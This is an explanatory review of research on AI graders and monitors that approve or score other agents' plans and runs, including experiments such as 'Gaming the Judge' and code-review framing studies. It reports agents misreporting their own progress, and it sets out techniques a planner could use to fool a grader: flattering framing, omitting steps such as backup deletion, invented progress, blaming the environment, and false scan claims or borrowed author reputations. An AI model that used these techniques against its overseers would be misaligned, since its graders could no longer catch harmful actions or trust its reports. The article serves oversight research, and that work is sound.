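# Who writes the description of a plan that an AI grader sees

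## What a grader sees, and who can write it

An AI grader is a language model that reads an account of another AI system's work and returns a verdict: approve or block, success or failure, or a numerical score. Papers also call it a judge, a monitor or a reviewer. The system being judged is the planner, whether it has only proposed a plan or has already acted. The grader's view is everything about the plan or run that somebody gives it to read. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this arrangement as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is what is being evaluated, C is the context supplied with it (such as a list of criteria or a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. A grader of this kind cannot open a file or query a database, so it has only x, C and what it learned in training to go on.

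Developers use the grader's verdicts as training rewards, as benchmark scores and as approvals before an action runs. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. A computer can check a program by running it, but a research plan has no answer to check. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore take the reward from a rubric, a list of criteria extracted from a published paper. They warn that when the question and the criteria come from the same passage, a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also trains a model on rubric grades for research plans, using the model's initial version as the grader.

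Benchmarks use graders to decide whether an agent completed its task correctly. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) studies clinical agents that look up laboratory results and order drugs in electronic health records, and a grader reads their runs for mistakes. Approving an agent's actions before they run has also become a common product feature. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the company's coding agent on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used a model to block dangerous actions since 14 August 2026. Previously, the user clicked "approve".

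### The three possible authors

The planner can write the text in a grader's view: a plan summary, the reasoning it produced along the way, or a closing report. A third party (a model or program that is neither planner nor grader, such as a separate summariser) can also write it. Or the view can hold the raw action record, which is the commands and the environment's responses, copied by a logging program without comment.

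Whoever builds the grading system chooses what the grader sees, and the choices differ a good deal. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that PR-Agent, a code-review tool, puts the contributor's own title, branch name and description next to the code change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a grader that receives the user's messages and the executable part of each command. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the grader into a bad decision. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical plants, tests a grader that sees proposed commands and a snapshot of the plant, along with a written diagnosis and a planning brief.

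The raw record still reflects the planner's influence, because the planner chose the commands and, with them, any new file names, script comments and messages that scripts print to the screen. Anthropic's engineers remove even the short descriptions that the agent attaches to its commands.

### An invented example: freeing disk space

In an invented case, a user asks a planner to free space on a server whose disk is almost full. The planner proposes to delete 6 GB of downloaded software packages, 14 GB of old logs and 180 GB of weekly backups, which are the only copies of anything older than a week. The user never mentioned backups.

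The planner's summary reads:

> This plan frees 200 GB by clearing leftover package downloads, month-old logs and bulky weekly backup sets. It restores a healthy amount of free space without interrupting running services.

A neutral summary by a third party reads:

> The plan deletes downloaded packages (6 GB), compressed logs older than 30 days (14 GB) and all weekly backups (180 GB). No step copies the backups elsewhere first. The user asked for disk space and did not mention backups.

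The bare commands are:

```
apt-get clean
find /var/log -name "*.gz" -mtime +30 -delete
rm -rf /srv/backup/weekly
```

Nothing in the planner's summary is false. A careful grader could notice "weekly backup sets" and reject the plan, but a hasty one would see a routine cleanup, with the backups listed third among unneeded files. The neutral summary gives the grader firm grounds to block the last step. It also shows that the two harmless steps free only a tenth of the space, which makes the decision harder. But the grader cannot check the neutral summary, and if the summariser worked only from the planner's account, it could only pass on what that account contained.

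The commands show that the plan deletes a directory, but only the directory's name suggests that it holds backups. A name like `/srv/d2/wk` would give no such clue. The commands also don't give sizes or show whether other copies exist. Anthropic has had to address this gap in practice. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard a programmer's unsaved changes, it now shows the grader the current state of the repository so that the grader can check what would be lost.

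### Framing, omission and fabrication

The planner's summary above is a case of framing, in which the facts stay in the view and only their wording, order or emphasis favours approval. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gives the example of a maximum cost of $8,900 that becomes "just $8,900", which keeps the figure but makes it sound small. A better grader could see through this, because the view still contains all the facts it needs.

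If the planner leaves a fact out of the description, the grader can't take it into account. Suppose the planner had written "Frees space by clearing leftover package downloads, month-old logs and other bulky files." Every word is still true. A suspicious grader might flag "other bulky files", but if the planner drops that phrase too, the sentence also fits a harmless plan that deletes only those downloads and logs. A grader that sees only the description must then treat the two plans alike, however intelligent it is.

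Fabrication puts a false statement into the view, for instance "An off-site copy of the weekly backups finished yesterday." A grader's ability to catch it depends on what else is in the view. The three commands don't show whether a copy was made yesterday, but a file listing from the off-site store would. A statement can also be both a fabrication and an omission. "Frees 200 GB by clearing package downloads and logs" leaves out the backups and is also false, since packages and logs come to 20 GB.

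Putting the commands beside the summary lets a grader discover omissions, but graders are poor at this, at least in medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes from consultations, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. The graders had the full transcript. When the error was an added or altered fact, they scored the flawed note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design of the grader. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not produce usable detection. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped, but even the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the sound ones.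 The equivalent for the disk plan would be to take the commands one at a time and look for each in the summary.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this worry in 2016, before the present generation of language models, under the name informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y), which B wants to make A try its best by B's own standard of value, U. This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot foresee where B's estimate will be wrong. According to the entry, B can fail to give such an estimate even when it is smarter than A. In the disk example, the planner may have looked inside the directory before proposing to delete it, and a smarter grader that receives only the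 path would not know what the planner saw.

### Plans before execution and finished runs

A plan that nobody has executed has no results, so its raw form is the list of concrete steps. A designer can add only the state of the system beforehand and perhaps a simulation of what the steps would do. In a typical example from *ReplayRCA* (2026), a supervising model sees the task, the available tools, the agent's steps so far and one pending action that cannot be undone. It must either let the action proceed or replace it with another. For the disk plan, an easy substitute for a simulation would be to list the files that each command would delete.

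Some checks on a bare command need no language model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a program that tests shell commands for correct syntax, existing tools and valid options. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands in a set of 9,930 and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. But this kind of check would pass the command that deletes the backups, because that command is valid.

The full record of a finished run, with every command and everything the environment sent back, gives a grader far more evidence than a plan does, but it still may not show the damage. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, and a disk-usage report afterwards would show 200 GB of new free space, which is what the user asked for. A finished run also adds a closing report, which the planner writes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent whose closing message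 announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database.

### Holding the actions fixed

To test whether a description sways a grader, a researcher has to change the description and nothing else. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) does this with agents that operate websites. Each step of a run has an observation (such as a screenshot), a piece of the agent's reasoning and an action. The experimenters rewrite all the reasoning, leave the observations and actions unchanged, and submit both versions to the same grader. They then measure the share of failed runs that the grader correctly failed at first but passed after the rewrite. An earlier trial in the same paper compared two live agents with different instructions on how to word their reasoning, but such instructions can also change what an agent clicks, which is why the actions have to stay fixed.

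Shahriar and colleagues apply the method to code review by keeping the code constant and varying the text around it. Giannouris and colleagues apply it to summarising by giving the summariser the same six facts with or without a goal to promote.

A count of flips needs a baseline, because a language model's decision can change when only the wording does. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, asked models to choose between two options in moral, medical and legal cases, then reframed the cases without altering the facts. On average, 28.6% of decisions flipped. In their tests on three small models, descriptions coloured by a particular value flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, while plain paraphrases with no slant flipped 18% to 22%, so roughly half of the flips from coloured descriptions may be noise from rewording. More vivid language flipped decisions no more often than paraphrase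 did. Verdicts can change even when the text is identical. When Ghafouri gave the same graders a tenth of the clinical cases again, 93.4% of the verdicts matched.

### Counting the errors

A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a bad plan or failed run, and a false rejection when it flags or blocks a good plan or correct run. Sources use "false positive" for both, so false-positive rates from different papers can measure opposite errors. *Gaming the Judge* uses the term for a failed run judged a success, which is a false acceptance. Anthropic uses it for a harmless command that the grader blocks, and Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, uses it for a flag on a faultless run, both of which are false rejections.

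Recall is the share of faulty runs that a grader flags. On its own it means little, since a grader that flags everything has perfect recall. Mohammadi therefore pairs each faulty run with the same run before the fault went in, and subtracts:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their fault-free twins flagged

A score of 0 means that the fault made no difference to the verdicts, and 1 is perfect. (Fox and colleagues give the same name to their coin-flip measure, on which chance is 0.5.) AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to graders that return a suspicion score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

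Ghafouri's clinical experiment uses these measures to study what belongs in a view. It took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six graders then read the runs in four views, each adding something to the one before. In all four rows below, the graders were told to examine each step.

| What the grader reads | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged by the fault | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
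|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| + the agent's commands | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| + the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| + the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The zero in the top row of the third column is the less obvious result. Those faults did change the answer, but a grader that reads a wrong potassium value has nothing to compare it with until the view includes the laboratory's own figure. False rejections also fell steeply when that figure was added. They matter more than one would think from the percentages, because faults are rare in ordinary use. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best grader's warnings would point to a real fault.

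Adding the agent's reasoning, the only addition that consists of the planner's own explanation, brought no overall gain. It lowered paired discrimination by 0.18 on runs where the agent had misreported a clinical value.

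## Web agents: same clicks, rewritten reasoning

In Ghafouri's clinical runs, seeing the agents' unaltered reasoning did not help the graders overall. *Gaming the Judge*, a January 2026 paper from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, tests a harsher case, in which the reasoning is rewritten to make a failed run look good. Its planners are web agents, language models that operate a browser by clicking and typing. The researchers chose them because a web agent cannot tamper with the pages it visits, so the screenshots stay reliable whatever the agent writes.

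One task in the paper was to find a hot-spring hotel package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, with breakfast and dinner. The agent clicked 31 March as the check-in date, although its reasoning at that step was "I need to select March 30, 2025, as the check-in date". It then filtered for the two meals and picked a room at ¥15,325 a night. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as grader, marked the run as failed because the check-in date was wrong.

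The researchers then replaced that sentence with "I've successfully selected March 30, 2025 as the check-in date" and a claim that the system had confirmed it. Gemini now passed the run, explaining that the agent had applied the required filters correctly. Gemini could easily have caught the error, because the list of actions it was given still included the click on "Mar 31".

### How the experiment works

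The paper writes a run of K steps as

T = ((o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K))

where o is the observation (here a screenshot), c the reasoning and a the action. Write J(T) for the grader's verdict and T̃ for the same run with every c rewritten. The paper's main measure, the share of correctly failed runs that pass after the rewrite, is then the flip rate:

flip rate = Pr[ J(T̃) = success | J(T) = failure ]

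The researchers also report the rise in false acceptances across all failed runs, including those the grader had passed from the start.

Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting. At each step it could use only what had happened up to that point, and it had to end each passage by naming the agent's real next action. It wrote five versions:

| Kind of rewriting | Group | What it does to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
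| Competence boosting | Style | Makes the agent sound confident and expert |
| Reflective reasoning | Style | Makes the agent sound slow and careful |
| Progress fabrication | Content | Reports completed steps that never happened |
| Environment blaming | Content | Puts errors down to invented faults in the website |
| Task reinterpretation | Content | Treats the task as a slightly different one that the actions do fulfil |

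The two changes of style are framing, and the first two changes of content are fabrication. Task reinterpretation falls between framing and fabrication. The paper groups it with the changes of content, but Claude's instructions for it ruled out invented facts.

The study used 800 runs on 659 tasks, such as shopping, finding lodging and looking up information. Of these runs, 300 came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), where experts had reviewed each run and marked it as a success or a failure. The study's researchers collected the other 500 and had GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, label the outcomes from the unaltered runs. The error rates in the paper imply that 360 of the 800 runs failed and 440 succeeded.

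GPT-5's labels were checked against one person's labels for only 50 runs, and the two agreed on all of them. The paper also scores two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on the same runs, and their scores are possible only if one of the two outcomes, success or failure, occurred just two or four times. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises that outcome. This uncertainty matters less for the flip rate than for the graders' ordinary accuracy, because a flip compares two verdicts by the same grader on the same clicks. Still, if GPT-5 wrongly labelled a run a failure, a grader that changed its verdict to success would be counted as fooled when it was right.

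The nine graders could all read images and ranged from small open models such as Pixtral-12B to GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Style against invented progress

Rewriting the reasoning to make the agent sound more competent, without adding claims, raised false acceptances by 5 to 10 percentage points. Adding claims of invented progress raised them by 20 to 30 points when the grader was GPT-4o or GLM-4.1V, a small open model. Averaged over the nine graders, invented progress was the most damaging of the five kinds of rewrite, and reflective reasoning had comparatively little effect.

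With the original reasoning, GPT-4o passed 105 of the 360 failed runs, or 29%. With invented progress, it reversed 41.8% of its other 255 verdicts, or about 107 runs, and its false acceptances rose by 27.3 points to roughly 56%. That rise is only 98 runs, so about 8 runs must have moved from pass to fail. The "up to 90%" rise in false acceptances reported in the abstract is a relative increase of this kind, a near doubling from 29%.

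Those 8 runs suggest that harmless rewording, which can also change a grader's verdict, doesn't by itself explain the results. If GPT-4o's verdicts had been changing at random, far more than 8 of the 105 runs it first passed should have become failures. Reflective reasoning also rewrites every sentence but had only a weak effect, which is further evidence that rewording alone isn't the cause. *Gaming the Judge* did not test a plain paraphrase, which would have measured the effect of rewording directly.

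A rewrite can also remove evidence of failure. In a task about a catalogue of plasmids (small DNA rings used in genetics), the original reasoning included several statements that a click had failed. The rewrite replaced these admissions with remarks about an unstable page layout. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing honest evidence from the effect of adding excuses.

### Why the evidence in view was not enough

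In the hotel case the grader believed a false statement over the action next to it. A grader made a different kind of mistake on a search for the highest price paid in 2021 for a high-rise apartment in Mission Bay, San Francisco. The agent found a sale for $1.08 billion, realised that the building was an office complex, and stopped to ask whether it should keep looking. Claude Sonnet 4 reasonably failed the run because the agent never found an apartment price. The confident rewrite kept the fact that the building was an office complex, but Claude passed that version and praised the agent for spotting the distinction. Claude repeated the relevant fact in its explanation but no longer required the agent to answer the original question.

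In a similar case, the agent searched for cruises through the Suez Canal by wandering around one company's website, found none and gave up. After a rewrite presented the wandering as a systematic review, Gemini judged that establishing the absence of such cruises was a valid result.

Some of the errors could come from trouble reading screenshots, which may make a grader rely more on the agent's written reasoning. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5-mini describe each screenshot and gave GPT-4o the descriptions instead of the images. Invented progress then raised false acceptances by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with the images. Difficulty reading images therefore explains part of the effect, but most of it remained when GPT-4o saw only text.

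*EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, found a much larger benefit from turning screenshots into text, though on undoctored runs. Its graders agreed with human judges 58% to 72% of the time when given raw screenshots, and 89% to 97% of the time when given evidence extracted from them in a separate step. The extraction can lose relevant details. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted catalogue left out the visual details that showed it.

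### Good graders that were easy to fool

*Gaming the Judge* scores ordinary accuracy with F1, which combines two shares: how many of the successful runs a grader passes, and how many of the runs it passes were really successful. The nine graders had similar F1 scores, between 0.81 and 0.88, but very different resistance to rewriting. The paper gives enough figures to compare four of them under invented progress:

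| Grader | F1, original reasoning | False acceptances, original reasoning | Rise with invented progress | Rise when warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.81 | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are practically tied on F1, but GPT-4o's false acceptances rose more than three times as much. The difference doesn't show up in F1 because GPT-4o also passes more of the runs that did succeed, which offsets its leniency. The ordinary rate of false acceptances looks like a better guide, because the two graders that passed the fewest failed runs at the start were also the hardest to fool. Four graders are too few to establish a rule, but this rate is easy to measure before using a grader.

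The table also shows why relative increases can mislead. A rise of 7.5 points more than doubled o4-mini's error rate because the rate started so low. Even after the rise, o4-mini passed about 14% of failed runs, half the share GPT-4o passed with the original reasoning.

### A planner that writes its own flattering text

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a smaller one in which the planner wrote its own description. They set up two GPT-5-mini agents in Browser Use, a tool that lets a language model control a browser, and gave both the same 50 tasks. They instructed one agent to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat any problem as minor. The agents' true success rates were nearly equal, but both graders overestimated the confident agent's rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9.

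This is closer to real use than the main experiment but weaker evidence, because the two agents' clicks could differ as well as their wording. With 50 tasks, each run changes the result by two points. Both gaps are also measured against the true results, and GPT-4o passes many failed runs even when the reasoning is ordinary, so some of its 22.9-point gap must come from its usual leniency rather than the confident tone.

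### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

The simplest remedy was to add a sentence or two to the grader's instructions, warning it that the agent's thoughts might be wrong or misleading and telling it to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. As the last column of the table shows, the warning cut the rise by more than half for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and by a third for GPT-4o, but barely reduced it for Pixtral.

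The second remedy was a rubric method called WebJudge, in which the grader first lists the task's key requirements and then checks the run against them. It reduced the effect for some graders, but less consistently than the warning did. Under either remedy, several graders still passed failed runs at a rate at least 10 points higher when the reasoning contained invented progress.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on ordinary runs from websites, desktop programs and a robot simulator. The grader first sees only the task and some initial information, such as the opening screenshot, and describes what good behaviour would look like. It then reads the run with that description beside it. This order keeps the agent's account from influencing the standard. Detection of failed runs improved by up to 25 points and accuracy by up to 14. The experiment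 did not include rewritten reasoning, so it is unknown whether the standard would hold up against a fluent false account. Setting the standard first seems likely to help in the Mission Bay case, where Claude relaxed it.

Additional computation helped less than the warning did. One method is to ask the same grader many times and take a majority vote. For GPT-4o under invented progress, going from 4 votes to 32 reduced the increase in false acceptances from about 93% to 84%. These must be relative increases, since they would otherwise contradict the paper's other figures. Given GPT-4o's ordinary false acceptance rate of 29%, the increase fell from roughly 27 percentage points to 24.5, so eight times as many votes helped less than a third as much as the warning. Voting helped proportionately more against a confident style. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 against both kinds of rewriting,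 although for style the benefit shrank at the largest reasoning budgets.

A majority vote corrects errors that vary between attempts, but it helps little when the same false sentence misleads the grader nearly every time. Andrade and colleagues also found that graders still tended to approve failed runs, both with voting and with models trained to reason at length. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for graders of computer-use agents, switching on explicit reasoning improved the weakest grader by 2.8 points and the strongest by only 0.4.

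#### The cost in good runs

These remedies also increased false rejections. The share of successful runs that the graders passed fell by 10 to 20 percentage points with strong warnings, and by a similar amount when the reasoning was deleted. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such remedies mostly make a grader stricter, without making it better at telling real progress from invented progress.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports the same pattern after a different change to what graders see. Adding a policy document to the instructions of two graders of customer-service runs did not change the weaker grader, but it made the stronger one "stricter, not more discriminating".

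Whether the warning is worth using depends on how common flattering reasoning is. Among the 440 successful runs in *Gaming the Judge*, a 10-point loss means the grader rejects 44 more good runs, whether or not anyone is trying to fool it. With the warning, GPT-4o accepts about 32 fewer bad runs, a nine-point improvement, but only when the reasoning contains invented progress. Someone choosing training data might accept that tradeoff, since a failed run teaches the model a mistake, while a rejected success can often be replaced. The warning would be a poor choice for scoring a benchmark, because it would make honest agents look worse than they are.

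### Do planners write like this unprompted?

Researchers asked Claude to write the false accounts in the main experiment, so the flip rates measure how vulnerable the graders are and don't estimate how often graders are misled in practice. A planner trained against a grader might find wordings that work better than the five in the study.

Ordinary agents sometimes produce the same kind of text. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to filter records by an ID number. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was in place, and a GPT-4o grader repeated the claim and passed the run. In another case, a shopper asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and described it as the right one, and a grader without the screenshots agreed.

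These cases were chosen to illustrate errors, so they don't show how often errors occur. But in the same study, none of the 12 graders reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each one passed had failed. The wrong text in both cases came from an agent that had misread the page or lost track of its progress, but the grader would face the same problem if the agent were deceptive.

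### Newer graders

All nine graders in *Gaming the Judge* date from 2025 or earlier. The later *OSReward* confirms that graders still lean towards approval, since 88% of the errors that eight graders made on desktop tasks were false acceptances. These rose from 20% to 37% of failed runs once a run passed 16 steps, because the last five screenshots could not show whether the whole task was complete. But *OSReward* did not rewrite the agents' words, so it can't show how much they contributed to the false acceptances.

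In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) ran a test much closer to the original, with video clips in place of web pages. The planner prompts a video generator for two events in a row, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. The grader must decide whether the second event happened. Xu kept the frames the same and added a log that reported success. On 59 clips where the second event was missing, three open Qwen graders accepted 7–19% of the clips without the log and 78–90% with it. When told to use only the frames, they still accepted 41–63%.

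The log hardly changed how often the newer commercial models accepted failed clips. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 12% without the log and 14% with it. GPT-5.5 stayed at 9% and Claude Opus 5 at 10%, but Xu's budget allowed only 34 failed clips for GPT-5.5 and 10 for Claude Opus 5, too few to rule out a modest effect. Better vision does not explain why the log had so little effect, since GPT-5.4-mini was not much better than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen grader at judging the frames alone. Xu suspects that the difference comes from how far training has taught each model to rely on a tool's log.

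The log also had little effect on the Qwen graders when the video clearly showed a different action from the one requested. They made mistakes on near misses, such as a video of a woman who holds the mug but never drinks. Web runs with one wrong date or one missing filter are near misses too.

Xu's experiment also shows what a lenient grader does to a system that tries to fix its own mistakes. A repair loop sends rejected clips back for another attempt, so a failed clip that the grader accepts the first time never gets repaired. If the grader accepts a share α₀ of the failures at first sight, then

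share of failures eventually fixed ≤ 1 − α₀

In a simulation with 36 failed clips, the 8-billion-parameter grader accepted 72% before any repair. The loop could therefore fix at most the other 28%, which it did. The grader then rated every clip correct. The log in this case held only the plan and a true note that the generator had run successfully, with no planted false statements.

A grader that resists a planner's account may still be swayed by other text it sees. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave graders tools to inspect files and query databases, then added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run. When the note said the run had succeeded, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 25% of the runs that it had correctly failed without the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 12%. These percentages are calculated the same way as the flip rate, but here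 the claim comes from a supposed third party. When the note said the run had failed, one grader checked a database and confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived as required, but still failed the run because of the expert's supposed verdict.

In a related test, where Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the errors in failed runs, a note among the agent's own messages had a little over half the effect of the same note in the grader's instructions. A one-line warning against trusting earlier reviews worked better than the warnings in *Gaming the Judge*, cutting the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. But when the grader had been wrong and the note pointed to the right answer, the warning also cut the share of verdicts that were corrected from 30% to 12%.

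## Code review: same code, different accompanying text

A grader reviewing a short function can read everything it has to judge, whereas the graders of web agents had to reconstruct each run from screenshots. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (June 2026), Shahriar and colleagues asked models whether functions were safe or vulnerable, where "vulnerable" means having a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For each function, they changed only the sentence or two above the code. Unlike the rewritten reasoning in the web experiments, those sentences never described what happened at any step.

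### Who would write each kind of text

The researchers varied the code's supposed author, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier security scan. They phrased each of these in two ways, and each phrasing had a reassuring and an alarming version.

| What varies | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author, security record | Principal security engineer, formerly at Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters | Newly hired junior developer |
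| Author, other record | Long-time contributor known for making the code faster | First-time contributor whose inefficient code another project rejected |
| Task, consequences | Recognising safe code prevents needless delays | Missing vulnerable code can cause a serious breach |
| Task, objective | Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify possible violations of the guidelines |
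| Earlier scan, explicit | The scan's verdict was SAFE | The scan's verdict was VULNERABLE |
| Earlier scan, implicit | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass |

Whoever runs the grader controls the wording of the task. A planner can't normally edit those instructions, but it could add a remark about needless delays to the description of its own change.

The scan result comes from the scanning tool if the review system copies it in directly. But a planner can also write "all security checks passed" in a commit message (the note attached to a saved change), and the grader may be unable to distinguish that claim from a real scan result. CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, puts both scanner verdicts and the contributor's description into its prompt. PR-Agent warns its model that descriptions and commit messages may be unreliable, but still includes them.

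The author's name usually comes from the account that submits the code, so a planner working under a respected engineer's account would inherit that engineer's reputation without writing anything. The name is also weak evidence of who made the change, because nothing proves it without a signature, and Shahriar and colleagues cite a finding that 95.4% of users do not sign their commits.

### How far the verdicts moved

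The study tested five open models (two versions of Llama, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The C/C++ test set had 435 vulnerable functions and a harmless counterpart for each. The Java and Python sets, with 1,242 and 970 functions, contained only vulnerable code, so they can't measure false rejections.

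For each model and wording, the researchers compared the share of vulnerable functions flagged, R, under the two versions. They then divided the gap by the share flagged under a neutral request to review the code:

relative shift = |R(alarming) − R(reassuring)| / R(neutral)

Across models, languages and wordings, the shift averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier scan and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These figures are not percentage points; in C/C++, the corresponding gaps averaged about 22, 16 and 14 percentage points.

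As in the web experiments, a low starting rate inflates the relative shift. The sentences about delays and breaches moved Llama 4's rate by 36 points and DeepSeek's by 20, but DeepSeek's relative shift was larger (61%, compared with 40% for Llama 4).

Compared with the neutral request, the remark about needless delays cut detections in C/C++ by 25 points on average, while the warning about a breach changed them by less than one point. An operator could therefore weaken a grader considerably with one well-meant sentence about avoiding delays. With the other task wording, the alarming version had the larger effect. Asking for violations raised detections by 16 points, while asking the model to verify compliance lowered them by 3.5.

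The wording of a question can have a similar effect outside code review. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts of legal, medical, financial and robotics cases fixed and varied the wording of the question, for instance by naming one possible answer. The nine open models tested could be accurate on average and still almost never answer every version of the same case correctly.

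The author's reputation affected the open models' detections about six times as much as the commercial models'. In four of the five open models, naming the security engineer as the author cut detections by 7 to 17 points from the neutral level, while naming the junior developer raised them by at most 7. A record unrelated to security affected the open models more than the security record did, by 24 points compared with 18.

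Some of this change may come from mentioning an author at all. Qwen flagged 39% of vulnerable C/C++ functions under the neutral request, 64% when the author was the long-time contributor, and 75% when it was the first-timer. Mentioning even the reassuring long-time contributor raised detections by more than the 11-point difference between the two authors. The study had no version with an author of unremarkable reputation, which would have separated the effect of mentioning an author from the effect of the author's reputation.

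### Models that moved the opposite way

The wording of the task moved all eight models in the expected direction, but the other texts sometimes had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 caught 4 points more of the vulnerable C/C++ functions when the text named the security engineer as the author than when it named the junior developer. It caught 9 points fewer after an explicit VULNERABLE verdict than after the neutral request. Mistral also caught fewer after that verdict, but 12 points more when the text reported only that the code had not passed its checks. The averages above ignore direction, so they include the full size of these reversals.

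Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 10 percentage points more of the vulnerable Java functions when the security engineer was the author. In C/C++, its totals hardly differed, but 12 verdicts changed in the expected direction and 15 in the opposite direction. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out. But only 27 verdicts changed among 435 functions, and ordinary variation between runs could explain that just as well.

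A planner that doesn't know which model will grade it therefore can't be sure that a boast about its author will help.

### Willingness to flag and ability to detect

Llama 3.3 shows the study's main finding most clearly. Suppose it reviews 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless functions. At the rates it had in the C/C++ test, the second pair of authors would produce these results:

| Text above the code | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | d′ | c |
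|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 52 | 49 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Long-time contributor | 39 | 35 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| First-time contributor | 85 | 80 | 0.21 | −0.94 |

Llama detected more than twice as many flaws when the code carried the first-timer's name, but its false rejections rose by almost the same amount. Its flags were right about half the time with either author, so the extra detections don't mean that the name made it better at finding flaws.

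The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. The theory treats a grader as if it gave every function a suspicion score and flagged those above a cut-off. If H is the share of vulnerable functions flagged and F the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. The first quantity, d′, measures how far apart the two groups of functions are in suspicion. A d′ of 1 would correspond, for example, to flagging 69% of vulnerable functions and 31% of harmless ones. The second, c, gives the position of the cut-off, and a lower c means that the grader flags more readily. Between the two authors, Llama's cut-off moved by 1.27 and its d′ by only 0.10.

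The other models followed the same pattern. Across all 48 combinations of model, kind of text and wording in C/C++, false rejections rose by 0.99 points for each point that detections rose. Only 14 combinations raised detections above the neutral level by more than they raised false rejections. The largest net gain was 3.6 points, and no commercial model had any net gain.

However, these graders had little ability to tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones even under the neutral request, possibly in part because they saw isolated functions without the rest of the program. Gemini did best, but it flagged about 80% of harmless functions as well as 92% of vulnerable ones. So the experiment can't show whether the same texts would impair a grader that is good at the task.

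Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested graders on a task they could do well. A user asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, and an assistant recommended one. The grader saw the candidates and a set of review excerpts, which always included the evidence against a bad recommendation. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work, from no account to an eight-step account in which the assistant falsely claimed to have double-checked the requirement the restaurant failed.

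The false claim rarely misled the five graders, which caught at least 99% of bad recommendations whichever account they saw. But when the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, false rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest one. Here, too, the cut-off moved while d′ stayed high (2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the longest), but this time the shift would have hurt a planner seeking approval. False rejections rose most for a Qwen model, from 58% to 96%, and only slightly for two Claude Opus models.

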